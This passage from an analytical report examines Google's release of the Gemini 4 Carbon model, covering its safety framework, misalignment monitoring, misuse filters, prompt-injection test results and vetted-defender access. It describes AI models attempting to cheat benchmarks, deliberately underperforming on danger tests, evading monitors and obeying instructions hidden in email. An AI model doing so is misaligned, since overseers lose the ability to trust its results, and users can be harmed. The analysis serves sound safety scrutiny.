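| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a result | 2+ |
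| Acceleration of AI research | Speed up AI progress well beyond its historical rate | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security level describes how well a company should protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Anyone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. The scale is based on one from RAND, an American research organisation.

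"Expected harm" means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. If a model raised the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack from 1% to 3%, it would add $200 million of expected harm a year, even if no attack happened. Nobody can measure such probabilities directly, so Google instead runs what it calls early warning evaluations, which test a model on tasks from specific threat scenarios. The testers try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing power, because an attacker would do the same.

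For each critical level, Google also sets an alert threshold, which a model should cross before it reaches the level itself. Suppose Google judged that a score of 80% on some test meant real danger, and that models could gain 15 points between one full assessment and the next. It would then set the alert at 65% or lower. (The numbers are invented.)

A model that crosses the threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may change the threshold. That makes sense when the threshold was too cautious, but it also lets Google change a threshold that its own model has just crossed.

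If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, Google has to develop safeguards, test them and estimate the remaining risk before releasing the model outside the company. It also has to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for the planned release. An internal governance body then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

In making that decision, Google considers how many people will get the model and what rival models can already do. If a rival's public model is equally dangerous and has weaker safeguards, Google may count its own release as adding little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every company follows it, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them. Google partly concedes this in the framework, where it writes that its measures will protect society only if all relevant organisations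 provide similar protection.

Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which cover harm that is significant but not severe. One level concerns weapons, and another concerns misalignment, which means a model acting in ways its developers did not intend. A model reaches the misalignment level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Google must then periodically assess the risk, including the risk from using the model inside the company.

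### Did Google have to assess Carbon separately?

The framework requires a full assessment before Google first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version of the model needs one only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the improvement could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk.

Carbon fits both descriptions. Kavukcuoglu titled the launch post "our next frontier model", which suggests a full assessment. But the model card, as paddo quoted it, describes Carbon as "based on Gemini 4 Argon", which could make it a later version. It clearly meets the first condition for reassessing a later version, because it scored well above Argon on both the Intelligence Index and ExploitGym. The second condition depends on Google's judgement.

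The governance body can also make an exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a small number of trusted testers, and approve them without a full assessment. The limited launch of 28 October might have qualified, but the public release on 10 November could not have. Google does not appear to have said which of these routes it took.

The alert thresholds work only if models don't improve by more than the safety margin between assessments. Carbon's arrival two weeks after Argon's public release makes that harder to ensure. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds when progress is fast.

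### What Google published about each model

Google released several safety documents with Argon. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach on 13 October, the same date as Argon's model card. The long safety report came out that month.

Carbon's model card was late by comparison. Google DeepMind's list of cards still lacked it after adding another model's card dated 5 November, eight days after Carbon's launch. However, paddo was able to quote Carbon's card around the time of the public release. Earlier Gemini cards have summarised results under the framework, so Carbon's may contain a verdict, but neither the launch coverage nor the Gemini page includes one.

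The table compares what Google covered in the Argon report with the results it announced for Carbon.

| Subject | Argon | Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Assessment against the critical level; outside testing | Three security benchmarks without guardrails |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Assessment against critical and tracked levels; outside testing | No announced result |
| Harmful manipulation | Assessment against the critical level; outside testing | No announced result |
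| Misalignment | Assessments of loss of control and of the model's behaviour | Almost 80% fewer serious alerts than Argon |
| Filters and refusals | Tests of coverage and of resistance to evasion | No announced result |
| Prompt injection | 0.7% of attacks succeeded | No attack succeeded |

Carbon is probably past at least the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose card dates from February, had already crossed it without reaching the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*. On ExploitGym, Carbon produced about forty times as many working exploits as that model, and different test conditions probably can't explain so large an increase. Carbon could still be below the threshold if Google has raised it a great deal since February.

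It is harder to say whether Carbon reached the critical level, because an exploit for a known flaw is only one part of a high-impact attack. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls clear cyber thresholds "inherently difficult" to establish because people keep finding new flaws and patching old ones. Since an ability that is dangerous this year may be ordinary next year, Google has equally good reason to revise its threshold and to publish where Carbon stands relative to it.

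Carbon's general progress is a reason to test again whether it could help with chemical and biological weapons. It scored about 12 percentage points higher than Argon on Terminal-Bench-Science and also showed more knowledge on AA-Omniscience. Neither test measures help with weapons, and a model can improve at data analysis without becoming more useful for making them. But the Argon results can't show how much Carbon's better grasp of laboratory work would help someone who wants to cause harm.

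A low score on a danger test can also be misleading, because a model may recognise the test and hold back. Google's Argon report has a section on this possibility, which it calls "evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance". If Carbon is better than Argon at noticing its circumstances, Google would have to repeat this check as well.

The framework's critical level for AI research depends on the difference between AI helping with research and AI greatly speeding up the whole process. In its Argon report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some parts of the work. About two weeks later, Google gave its AI models part of the credit for Carbon's quick arrival, and it used this more exciting description for marketing. The two statements can both be true, because a tool can be useful without speeding up the whole process by much.

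### Fewer misalignment alerts

Google monitors its models while they do coding work for its own teams. According to Constantin, Carbon set off almost 80% fewer high-severity misalignment alerts than Argon. This is encouraging because it comes from real work, where the model has less reason to act as if it were being tested. Google didn't say how many alerts there were or how much work the models did, so the remaining rate could be trivial or worrying.

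The number of alerts depends on how many wrong actions the monitor catches, as well as on how many the model takes. Suppose Argon takes 100 seriously wrong actions and the monitor catches 90. Carbon does the same amount of work and sets off 18 alerts, a fall of 80%. If the monitor still catches 90% of wrong actions, Carbon took 20. But if Carbon's wrong actions are harder to recognise and the monitor catches 30%, Carbon took 60, and the number missed rose from 10 to 42. There is no sign that this happened. Google could check by having people review a random sample of runs that set off no alert, and publish the results.

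Google claims that Carbon never cheated successfully on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but Pogorelec reports that it still tried to cheat in 0.4% of cases.

### Safeguards against misuse

Carbon's safeguards build on Argon's. Pogorelec lists training, real-time defences against misuse, resistance to prompt injection and monitoring of the model's reasoning, but the detailed descriptions cover Argon's version of these safeguards.

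In refusal training, which happens before release, developers give a model harmful requests and similar-looking harmless ones, and reward it for refusing the former and helping with the latter. Google DeepMind says Argon should refuse harmful requests but still help with legitimate dual-use science. Models need to make the same distinction in security work.

Filters check requests and answers while people use the model, and can block answers the model itself would have given. In the Argon report, Google covers two kinds of test for these safeguards. Coverage tests check whether they respond to the kinds of requests they should stop. Robustness tests check whether they still work against a jailbreak, a request worded to get around them. A system can do well on coverage and badly on robustness, because an attacker who gets a refusal can rephrase the request.

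Even a good filter blocks many honest users when attackers are rare. Suppose Google receives 100,000 security requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 2% of the legitimate ones would stop 95 malicious requests and 1,998 legitimate ones. If it wrongly blocked only 1% of legitimate requests, it would still stop 999 of them, more than ten for each malicious request it blocked.

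This is the best argument for checking who the user is as well as the content of the request. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Google took this approach with Argon, giving it to trusted cyber defenders "without cyber guardrails". For those users, safety depends mostly on Google choosing them well and noticing misuse afterwards.

Monitoring accounts after release can catch misuse that a filter misses. Someone might split an attack into twenty requests that each look harmless, but a review of the whole account may reveal the pattern. Google can then restrict or close the account. Monitoring works better against repeated misuse than against a single harmful answer, because the user already has that answer by the time anyone reviews it.

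These layers help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose training and filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are independent, only 1% of harmful requests get past both, but the figure rises to almost 10% if the same wording defeats both. Google does not appear to have published results for Carbon's whole system, which could clarify how much the failures overlap.

### What zero successful prompt injections can show

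Prompt injection is an attack on an agent through the material it reads. For example, an agent sorting a company's email might read a message containing hidden instructions to forward all invoices to an outside address. The attack succeeds if the agent obeys, even though its user did nothing wrong. Training the agent to refuse harmful requests helps little, because forwarding an invoice is usually harmless.

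Google tested Carbon on the Indirect Prompt Injection Benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company. No attacks on Carbon succeeded, while 0.7% of those on Argon did. TrustList describes this as one of Google's own evaluations, so Gray Swan supplied the benchmark but apparently did not check the result.

Google does not appear to have published how many attacks the test included or how many times it tried each one. If Argon's 0.7% is the share of all attempts that succeeded, there must have been at least 134 attempts, because one success in 133 rounds to 0.8%, and there could have been far more.

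The number matters here for the same reason as in Google's count of zero successful cheating. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the probability of no successes in *n* independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 5%, which matches the usual 95% standard, gives roughly 3 divided by *n* as the highest success rate still plausible after a perfect result.

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
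|---|---|
| 134 | 2.2% |
| 430 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A perfect score on fewer than about 430 attempts would not show that Carbon's true rate is below Argon's 0.7%, while a perfect score on 10,000 would show a large improvement. This holds only if the attempts are independent, so a thousand variations on ten tricks are weaker evidence than a thousand different tricks.

Even a low success rate matters because attackers can easily repeat an attack. An attack that works 0.7% of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Someone who hides instructions on a popular web page may get that many tries in an hour.

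The test also used only existing attacks. A determined attacker can study what Carbon ignores and write something new, and public release gave many more people the chance to do that. The zero is therefore good evidence that Carbon resists familiar attacks, but weak evidence about attacks designed for it. A company that lets an agent read outside email should still require a person's approval before the agent can pay anyone.

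### Monitoring and sealed test environments

Prompt injection and misalignment can both lead an agent to do things its user didn't want. Google DeepMind says it monitors both Argon's actions and its chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning, and stops the agent when necessary. The reasoning can reveal a bad plan before the model carries it out. But it doesn't record everything that determines a model's behaviour, and it can look harmless even when an action is unsafe, so monitoring the actions as well can catch problems that the reasoning doesn't show.

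Stopping an agent is much more useful than reporting it later, because an agent can delete a database in one step. But on a job lasting days, every false alarm can interrupt hours of useful work, so Google has a commercial reason not to make the monitor too sensitive. As far as the launch coverage shows, Google has not published a false-alarm rate for Carbon.

The last safeguard protects Google's own systems and everyone connected to them. Developers test agents in sandboxes, computer environments cut off from the rest of the network. In a security test without guardrails, a capable model is told to break into computer systems, so a gap in the sandbox could lead to a real attack. The agent might also find the test's answers outside the sandbox, which would make the results unreliable.

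Google DeepMind says it is "hardening" these environments by isolating and sealing them before high-risk training or tests begin. The wording suggests the work was unfinished. ExploitGym is the kind of test that needs this protection, but Google does not appear to have described the environment it used to test Carbon on ExploitGym.

### What changed before the public release?

At the launch, Google said it would gather feedback from the early users and refine the safeguards before releasing Carbon widely. Kavukcuoglu announced the public release thirteen days later.

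Google does not appear to have published what, if anything, it changed in between. It might have adjusted the filters to block fewer harmless requests, closed a loophole that a defender found, or decided the existing settings were good enough. If it followed its own framework, the governance body had accepted the remaining risk by 10 November.

Thirteen days is enough time to fix specific faults, but it is short for learning how people misuse a model, especially since the early users were defenders Google had chosen because it trusted them. They could report when the safeguards got in their way, or deliberately attack the safeguards as a test. But Google would learn little from their ordinary work about what a criminal might try.

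### Outside testing

Google covers independent external testing of Argon in its chapters on weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation. For Carbon, TrustList reports that Google was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. No results from that process appear to be public. Taking part doesn't mean the government approved the model, and because the process is voluntary, the government may have no power under it to delay a release.

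Outside testing is most useful when the developer can't see the questions, because the developer could otherwise train the model to pass them, even by accident. Testers can send their questions to a model on the developer's servers, so they don't need a copy of the weights. However, they need access to the model without its filters, as Google had for its own security tests.

Readers also need to know who the testers are. Google did not name the outside testers of Gemini 3 Pro, its main model in late 2025, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that readers could not verify that they were reputable. He argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts when a model comes out and publish detailed reports later. This seems right. A company may have security reasons for keeping the test questions secret, but those reasons rarely apply to the testers' names.

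### Disclosure and self-assessment

Critics had complained about Google's safety documents well before Carbon. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March without a safety report. Critics said this broke promises Google made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

Google then published a model card, which an AI governance expert called "meager". A spokesperson told Fortune that Google would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Kevin Bankston, an AI policy specialist, replied on X that one report per family might omit separate results for versions adapted for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

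That policy would explain why Argon has a long report and Carbon apparently does not. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covered the previous generation. The policy is defensible. If Carbon is a further development of Argon, much of the Argon report still applies, including its threat scenarios and safeguard descriptions. Rewriting 90 pages every two weeks would take time that people could spend testing models.

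But Bankston's objection applies well to Carbon. Google advertised the model's gains in coding and cybersecurity, the two fields Bankston named, and its higher hallucination rate shows that its behaviour changed too. A short supplement with Carbon's results at each critical level would answer most of the objection without repeating the long report.

*How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, which compares documents from four AI companies, proposes a useful standard for such a supplement. It argues that an outside reader should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the safeguards and finally to the risk that remains. For Carbon, a reader can see a few measurements and a list of safeguards, but Google's announcement leaves out the steps that would connect them to its decision to release the model.

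Google also sets the levels, runs most of the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, while competing to release models quickly. To address this, its framework provides for internal legal, compliance and safety reviews, with outside experts "where required or appropriate". Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

Some subjectivity is unavoidable because no formula can turn an ExploitGym score into a probability of disaster, so it matters more who makes the judgment. Under its framework, Google aims to share relevant information with governments if a model at a critical level poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. But Google decides whether a model meets that description, so an official who would disagree might never receive the information needed to challenge the decision.

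## Who could use Carbon first, and on what terms?

For thirteen days, only security teams that Google had chosen could use Carbon. They got access through the Fairwind Program, which checks an organisation's background and then limits who in the organisation may use the models and for what. On 10 November Google opened Carbon to paying customers but kept its special cyber models for approved partners.

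### Three stages of access

In the week of 28 October, Google gave Carbon to what Kavukcuoglu called "a subset of cyber defenders". It planned to add more Fairwind partners gradually before any wider launch, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon with cyber focus*. Google does not appear to have said how many organisations were in the first group or when it began adding others. A partner that joined halfway through the restricted launch got access only about a week before the public.

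The third stage came on 10 November. HelenTech's *Google、先行公開していた「Gemini 4 Carbon」を開発者や AI Ultra ユーザー向けにも提供開始* (2026) lists where people could find the model:

- Developers could use it through the Gemini API, the service that lets other software call Google's models, on a paid plan in Google AI Studio.
- Companies could use it through Gemini for business.
- Individuals needed a subscription to Google AI Ultra. Google was adding Carbon step by step to their versions of Antigravity, the Gemini app and the AI Mode of Google Search.

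Google promised Carbon to "consumers" in its announcement, but the only consumers who got access were Ultra subscribers. Google recommended that most people keep using Argon for ordinary software and office work, and save Carbon for very hard jobs such as multi-step debugging or open-ended research. Many who gained access that day probably had little reason to switch.

### Which organisations qualify

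Google launched the Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026, eight weeks before it announced Carbon. Four Flynn, a Google vice president for security and privacy, described the scheme in a launch post. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, named three groups that would get access first:

- governments and national cyber authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
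- core technology platforms, whose software millions of other people depend on

A single repair by a member of the third group can protect a huge number of users. If a widely used operating system has a flaw, its maker can fix it once, while each hospital or power company could only protect its own machines.

Flynn said the programme had more than 650 participating partners on the day it opened, but only a selection of them got Carbon first. Google DeepMind also limits its special cyber models to "a set of" the partners, according to the scheme's own page, *Fairwind Program*. The number of organisations with early access to Carbon could have been a few dozen or several hundred.

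The programme admits organisations, with no obvious way for individuals to join. That leaves out independent researchers, some of whom find serious flaws and report them for a reward. The programme is also poorly suited to small hospitals and town water companies, which may have no security team. Google's charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 cyber clinics, which have given free help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and public utilities. Flynn doesn't say whether the clinics can use the restricted models on their clients' behalf.

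### Admission and conditions

An organisation first has to apply. At the end of October, *Gemini 4 Carbon: erst für Cyber-Verteidiger* (Cornelißen, 2026) described an application form. By late November, the programme page directed applicants to their Google Cloud account team or, if they weren't yet customers, to instructions for getting started with Google Cloud.

Google then checks the applicant's background. It looks at the organisation's security history and at whether it has a record of operating ethically. A company that has repeatedly lost customer data might fail the first part, since thieves could steal its access to the model as well. A firm that has sold spying tools to repressive governments might fail the second. (Both examples are guesses, because Google doesn't publish the standard an applicant has to meet.)

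Google promises to answer eligible applicants "as soon as we can" but sets no deadline. Thirteen days after its launch, Carbon became available to everyone who paid, so an organisation that applied on 28 October could easily have still been waiting for an answer by then.

Successful applicants agree to several conditions:

| Condition | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Only internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams may use the cyber models | Casual use by other staff |
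| Each person logs in separately | Shared passwords that hide who did what |
| Phishing-resistant login | Stolen accounts |
| The organisation tracks employees' access and use | Misuse by its own staff |
| No sharing, redistribution or sale of access | Use by people Google hasn't checked |

Incident response teams deal with attacks that are under way or have just happened. Like penetration testers, they often need help that looks malicious out of context, so it makes sense to admit both groups but not departments such as marketing.

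Phishing-resistant login is stronger than the usual code sent by text message. A criminal can build a fake login page, capture the password and code an employee types in, and immediately use both on the real site. A hardware security key prevents this because it responds only to the real site's address. The usage records matter because a key can't stop an employee who logs in properly and then attacks somebody.

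The conditions also allow partners to do dual-use work with the models for defence and academic research. Google DeepMind's examples are authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis. In a threat simulation, a team imitates a real attacker against a system it has permission to test. Reverse engineering means working out how a program works without its source code, which defenders often have to do with malicious software.

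These rules rely heavily on the partner organisation to enforce them. Google can refuse an applicant or cut off an account, but the partner has to limit access to the right teams and track what they do.

Another term increases this dependence. According to Cornelißen, the programme's FAQ offers partners zero data retention when they use the model directly as a managed service, which normally means the provider doesn't keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. This protects partners, because their requests may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and a store of them would be valuable to thieves. But Google also can't review conversations it hasn't kept, so the partner's own records might be the only place to spot an attack split across many requests. Google could still check each request as it arrives, though this helps less as it switches off more of those checks for defenders.

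### Which guardrails did Google loosen?

Argon set the precedent for Carbon's restricted launch. On 1 October, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that the model was going to a select group in the Fairwind Program. "Guardrail-free" is probably too broad, since Zorz mentioned only cyber guardrails. If only those were removed, Argon kept its protections against helping with chemical or biological weapons.

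It is less clear whether Carbon's first users had the model without guardrails. Google ran its security benchmarks on Carbon that way, and Kovacs (2026), in *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model*, reported that access was limited to vetted defenders. Neither fact settles whether Google also removed the guardrails for those defenders. It had done so with Argon only four weeks earlier, so at least some of Carbon's early users probably did not have the full public filters. But Google does not appear to have stated which filters it switched off, or for whom.

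To judge the first stage, it matters whether the early users had Carbon with its filters on, as the public would two weeks later, or with them off, in a version the public would not get at all.

### What have partners reported?

Wiz, Google's own security company, is the partner whose use is easiest to trace. It was an early tester of Google's first special cyber model in July. Cornelißen writes that Wiz had already used Argon on 19 August to find a group of flaws known as php2shell, two weeks before the Fairwind Program opened and almost two months before Argon's general release. Wiz therefore had a much longer head start than most outside partners could have had.

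Kovacs reported that Google also credited Argon with finding a critical vulnerability in software that hospitals around the world use. The programme is meant to find flaws like this, but the claim is Google's account of its own model, not a hospital's report.

Flynn's launch post shows partners' logos and comments, but the comments are about Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, the model offered in September, so they aren't evidence about Carbon. A company also chooses which customer comments to include in its announcements. No outside member of Carbon's first group appears to have published how many flaws it found with the model, how many it fixed or how often the model raised a false alarm. Thirteen days may have been too short for that, and defenders have good reason not to disclose a flaw until a patch is out.

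Japan was to get access on a larger scale. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* reports that Google Cloud would offer Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber to government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure there. The model may be a separate cyber version of Carbon, as its name suggests, or ordinary Carbon with looser filters.

### Google's special cyber models

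Google began restricting cyber models before it had a name for the programme. This is how access developed during 2026:

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners, "soon", in a limited pilot |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Fairwind partners |
| By 1 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Selected Fairwind partners |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | Paying users |
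| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected Fairwind partners |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Paying developers, businesses and Ultra subscribers |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon | Paying customers, with a security variant to follow for Fairwind partners |

The first two were small, cheap models. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) explains that Google gave Gemini 3.5 Flash extra training in finding, confirming and patching flaws. Partners would use it only inside CodeMender, a Google agent that searches code for flaws and repairs them. CodeMender runs the model several times on the same code, and its sub-agents then combine their findings into one report.

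A cheap model suits this method because finding flaws is largely a search problem. Suppose one run has a 30% chance of finding a particular flaw. Five independent runs would find it at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

So five runs of a cheap model could beat a single run of an expensive one that finds the flaw 60% of the time, but only if the runs differ. A model that takes the same approach every time will still miss the flaw after five attempts.

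Google tested this itself, on its own software, Chrome's V8. Over a fixed number of runs, Flash Cyber found 55 different confirmed problems, compared with 47 for ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. It found 10 problems that neither of the other models did. The extra training therefore raised the count by 17%, a useful but modest gain.

The small model could do damage too. A Google team used it to look for flaws in the company's cloud systems, and within two hours it had found some that would let an attacker run code remotely. It also wrote an exploit that worked every time and got past two standard protections, one that places a program's data at unpredictable memory addresses and one that stops writable memory from running as code. Popa and Flynn said the pilot was limited because the technology is dual-use.

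Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber replaced that model in September. It shares its technical foundation with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a public model released the same day, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities* (2026). Flynn was still recommending small models to defenders then, and warned that very large frontier models could be expensive to deploy and difficult to control. About four weeks later, Google offered defenders Argon, a frontier model. Its advice had plainly changed, although the two approaches can work together, with a cheap model scanning every change to a program and a large one taking on the hardest flaws.

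The limits on how partners use the models also seem to have loosened. In July, partners were to have Flash Cyber only through CodeMender, which is built to find and fix flaws. The later programme page offers partners the cyber models and says they "can" use them in CodeMender, while the FAQ that Cornelißen cites covers direct use. A skilled team can do much more with a model it controls directly, including things CodeMender's designers never planned for.

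Google followed a different order with Neon, which it announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Paying customers got the ordinary version on 18 November. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* reports that a security-focused variant would go first to trusted defenders in the Fairwind Program over the following days. That directory entry doesn't specify whether the variant has weaker filters, extra security training or both, so it is too early to call it less restricted than the ordinary version.

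If TrustList is right, Fairwind members got a version of Neon that other customers couldn't have, but they no longer got the ordinary version before everyone else. Google may have seen little point in holding the ordinary version back, because Neon is the middle model of its family and Carbon was already public.

### Security work for everyone else

After 10 November, a developer with paid access could use Carbon on security problems without joining anything. Google advertised the model's cybersecurity skills to developers that day, so it clearly expected them to do some security work with it.

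Google Cloud customers could also use CodeMender, an agent that scans and repairs code. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber becomes a vulnerability hunter* reports that Google opened a preview of the agent to customers in July, running on its generally available models. They could use it without passing the Fairwind checks, but they couldn't run it with the special cyber models. Carbon became generally available in November, which should have made it eligible for CodeMender, though Google does not appear to have confirmed that customers could select it there.

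The limits on ordinary users are less clear, because Google does not appear to have published a list of security requests that public Carbon refuses. Google's public models already had safeguards against cyber offence in July, when Google strengthened them for Gemini 3.6 Flash and trained that model to refuse fewer beneficial requests. Carbon very likely has similar safeguards.

Google vets organisations before letting them do threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis as Fairwind partners. This is the best clue to what its public models restrict, since Google would hardly need the vetting if those models helped freely with all three tasks. A shop's programmer may therefore get a patch for the shop's own checkout page, but not an exploit to convince a sceptical manager.

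Guardrails can also interfere with purely defensive work. Google tested models on finding flaws in new changes to Chrome's code before they reached users. It left out Claude models newer than Opus 4.6 because, as Popa and Flynn explain, their guardrails made them refuse the task. Carbon's filters may handle such requests better, but a company that plans to scan all its code with the public model should first try it on a few hundred files and count the refusals.

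## Does giving defenders a head start make the public safer?

Giving defenders early access to Carbon probably made the public slightly safer, but Google has published no results that would confirm it. In thirteen days, a good security team can find flaws and repair software that it runs itself, but getting a repair to everyone who uses a program usually takes much longer.

Flynn gave Google's reasoning in September. Early access gives defenders a "vital adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before criminals can exploit the new abilities. The argument depends on four premises:

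1. The model finds flaws that nobody else would find soon.
2. Defenders can fix those flaws before the head start ends.
3. Attackers have no equally good tool in the meantime.
4. The guardrails hold once the model is public.

If the guardrails were perfect, the public model would be useless to attackers and defenders wouldn't need a head start. The weaker the guardrails are, the more each early repair protects the public, but the more damage attackers can also do through flaws that defenders haven't fixed.

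### Would someone else have found the flaws?

The best evidence that a new model can find flaws others miss comes from Anthropic. In April it released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through its Project Glasswing scheme. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). That was more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

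Carbon was a much smaller improvement. On SEC-bench Pro, which tests finding known flaws, it scored 88.2% to Argon's 83.4%, a difference of about 16 flaws out of 344. Some Fairwind partners had been using Argon without cyber guardrails since about 1 October. For them, Carbon mainly added skill at exploiting flaws, which helps a team decide what to fix first.

Other people find some of the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities. By November, Anthropic had marked only 4% of its findings in open-source software as duplicates (1,654 of 37,966), according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). That share could rise as people check more of the findings.

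Most new flaws never matter to the public because nobody attacks them. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI's help. That rate, 1.3%, is about the same as for flaws in general. Early repairs may have lowered it, but it still suggests that the benefit of a head start comes from a small minority of flaws.

### Can defenders fix flaws in thirteen days?

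Several organisations measure how quickly people patch and attack software. CyberScoop reports figures from Verizon's annual study of data breaches, which covered more than 13,000 organisations. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business.

| What it measures | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon's restricted stage | 13 | Launch dates |
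| Average time to patch a serious flaw that Mythos Preview found | 14 | Anthropic |
| Median time for an organisation to fully patch a flaw, 2025 | 43 | CyberScoop |
| Median time from a flaw's publication to known exploitation, first half of 2026 | 80 | Garrity |
| Average time from a patch's release to exploitation, 2025 | −7 | Kutscher |

Suppose a Fairwind partner found a serious flaw in an open-source program on 28 October and told the maintainers that day. At Anthropic's average of two weeks, they would finish the patch on 11 November, the day after Carbon's public release. A company that then took Verizon's median of 43 days to install it would finish on 24 December.

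Many organisations never finish patching. CyberScoop reports that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as being exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median patching time had also risen, from 32 days to 43. These figures predate the surge in AI-assisted flaw finding, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) points out, so organisations were already falling behind before it began.

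A patch can temporarily increase the danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then build an exploit to use against anyone who hasn't updated. Carbon's clearest lead in security is in turning known flaws into exploits, so the risk depends heavily on whether its public guardrails block requests to do this.

Companies can patch their own code much faster. Anthropic's customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Anthropic explains that open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. Thirteen days may be enough for a web service, which is the easiest case because the operator can change its servers without asking customers to install anything.

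The last row of the table supports giving defenders good tools early. An average of −7 days means attackers often strike before a patch exists, although a few very early attacks can pull an average down. Garrity found that 23.4% of the flaws newly known to be under attack in early 2026 had been exploited on or before the day they were published. Fast patching after publication is too late for those victims, who would have been helped only if defenders had found the flaws before attackers did.

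### Did attackers have an equal tool?

When Google announced Carbon, attackers could already pay for GPT-6 Astra, which came within three points of it on SEC-bench Pro. OpenAI had launched Astra almost eight weeks earlier, on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow "in the coming days".

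OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) rates Astra's cyber capability as "Critical", the first time the company has given a model that rating. The rating means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still deployed Astra broadly, relying on stronger protections against misuse.

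An attacker who could get past Astra's guardrails would therefore have gained little from using Carbon to look for flaws. Restricting Carbon mattered more for exploits, where its lead over Astra was much larger.

A lead can disappear quickly, as Mythos Preview's did. It had the highest score in the original ExploitGym results, solving 17.5% of the tasks. Five months after Glasswing began, OpenAI was releasing Astra, which scores 42.4% in Google's table, though perhaps under easier conditions.

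Open-weight models, which anyone can download, pose a different problem because an attacker can retrain them to remove their refusals. Nobody appears to have published how many months these models trailed Carbon in cybersecurity, and Google's table doesn't include any of them. On the Intelligence Index, the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 in late October. That is a large gap in general ability, but it covers only one open-weight model, and the index doesn't test hacking. The lag was probably longer than the thirteen-day head start, in which case open-weight models didn't shorten it.

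Attackers also don't need the best AI. They got in through exploits in 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Kutscher attributes most successful intrusions to human and organisational failures. Even if every vulnerability were patched, a criminal could still phone a help desk and persuade an employee to reset a password.

### Will the guardrails hold?

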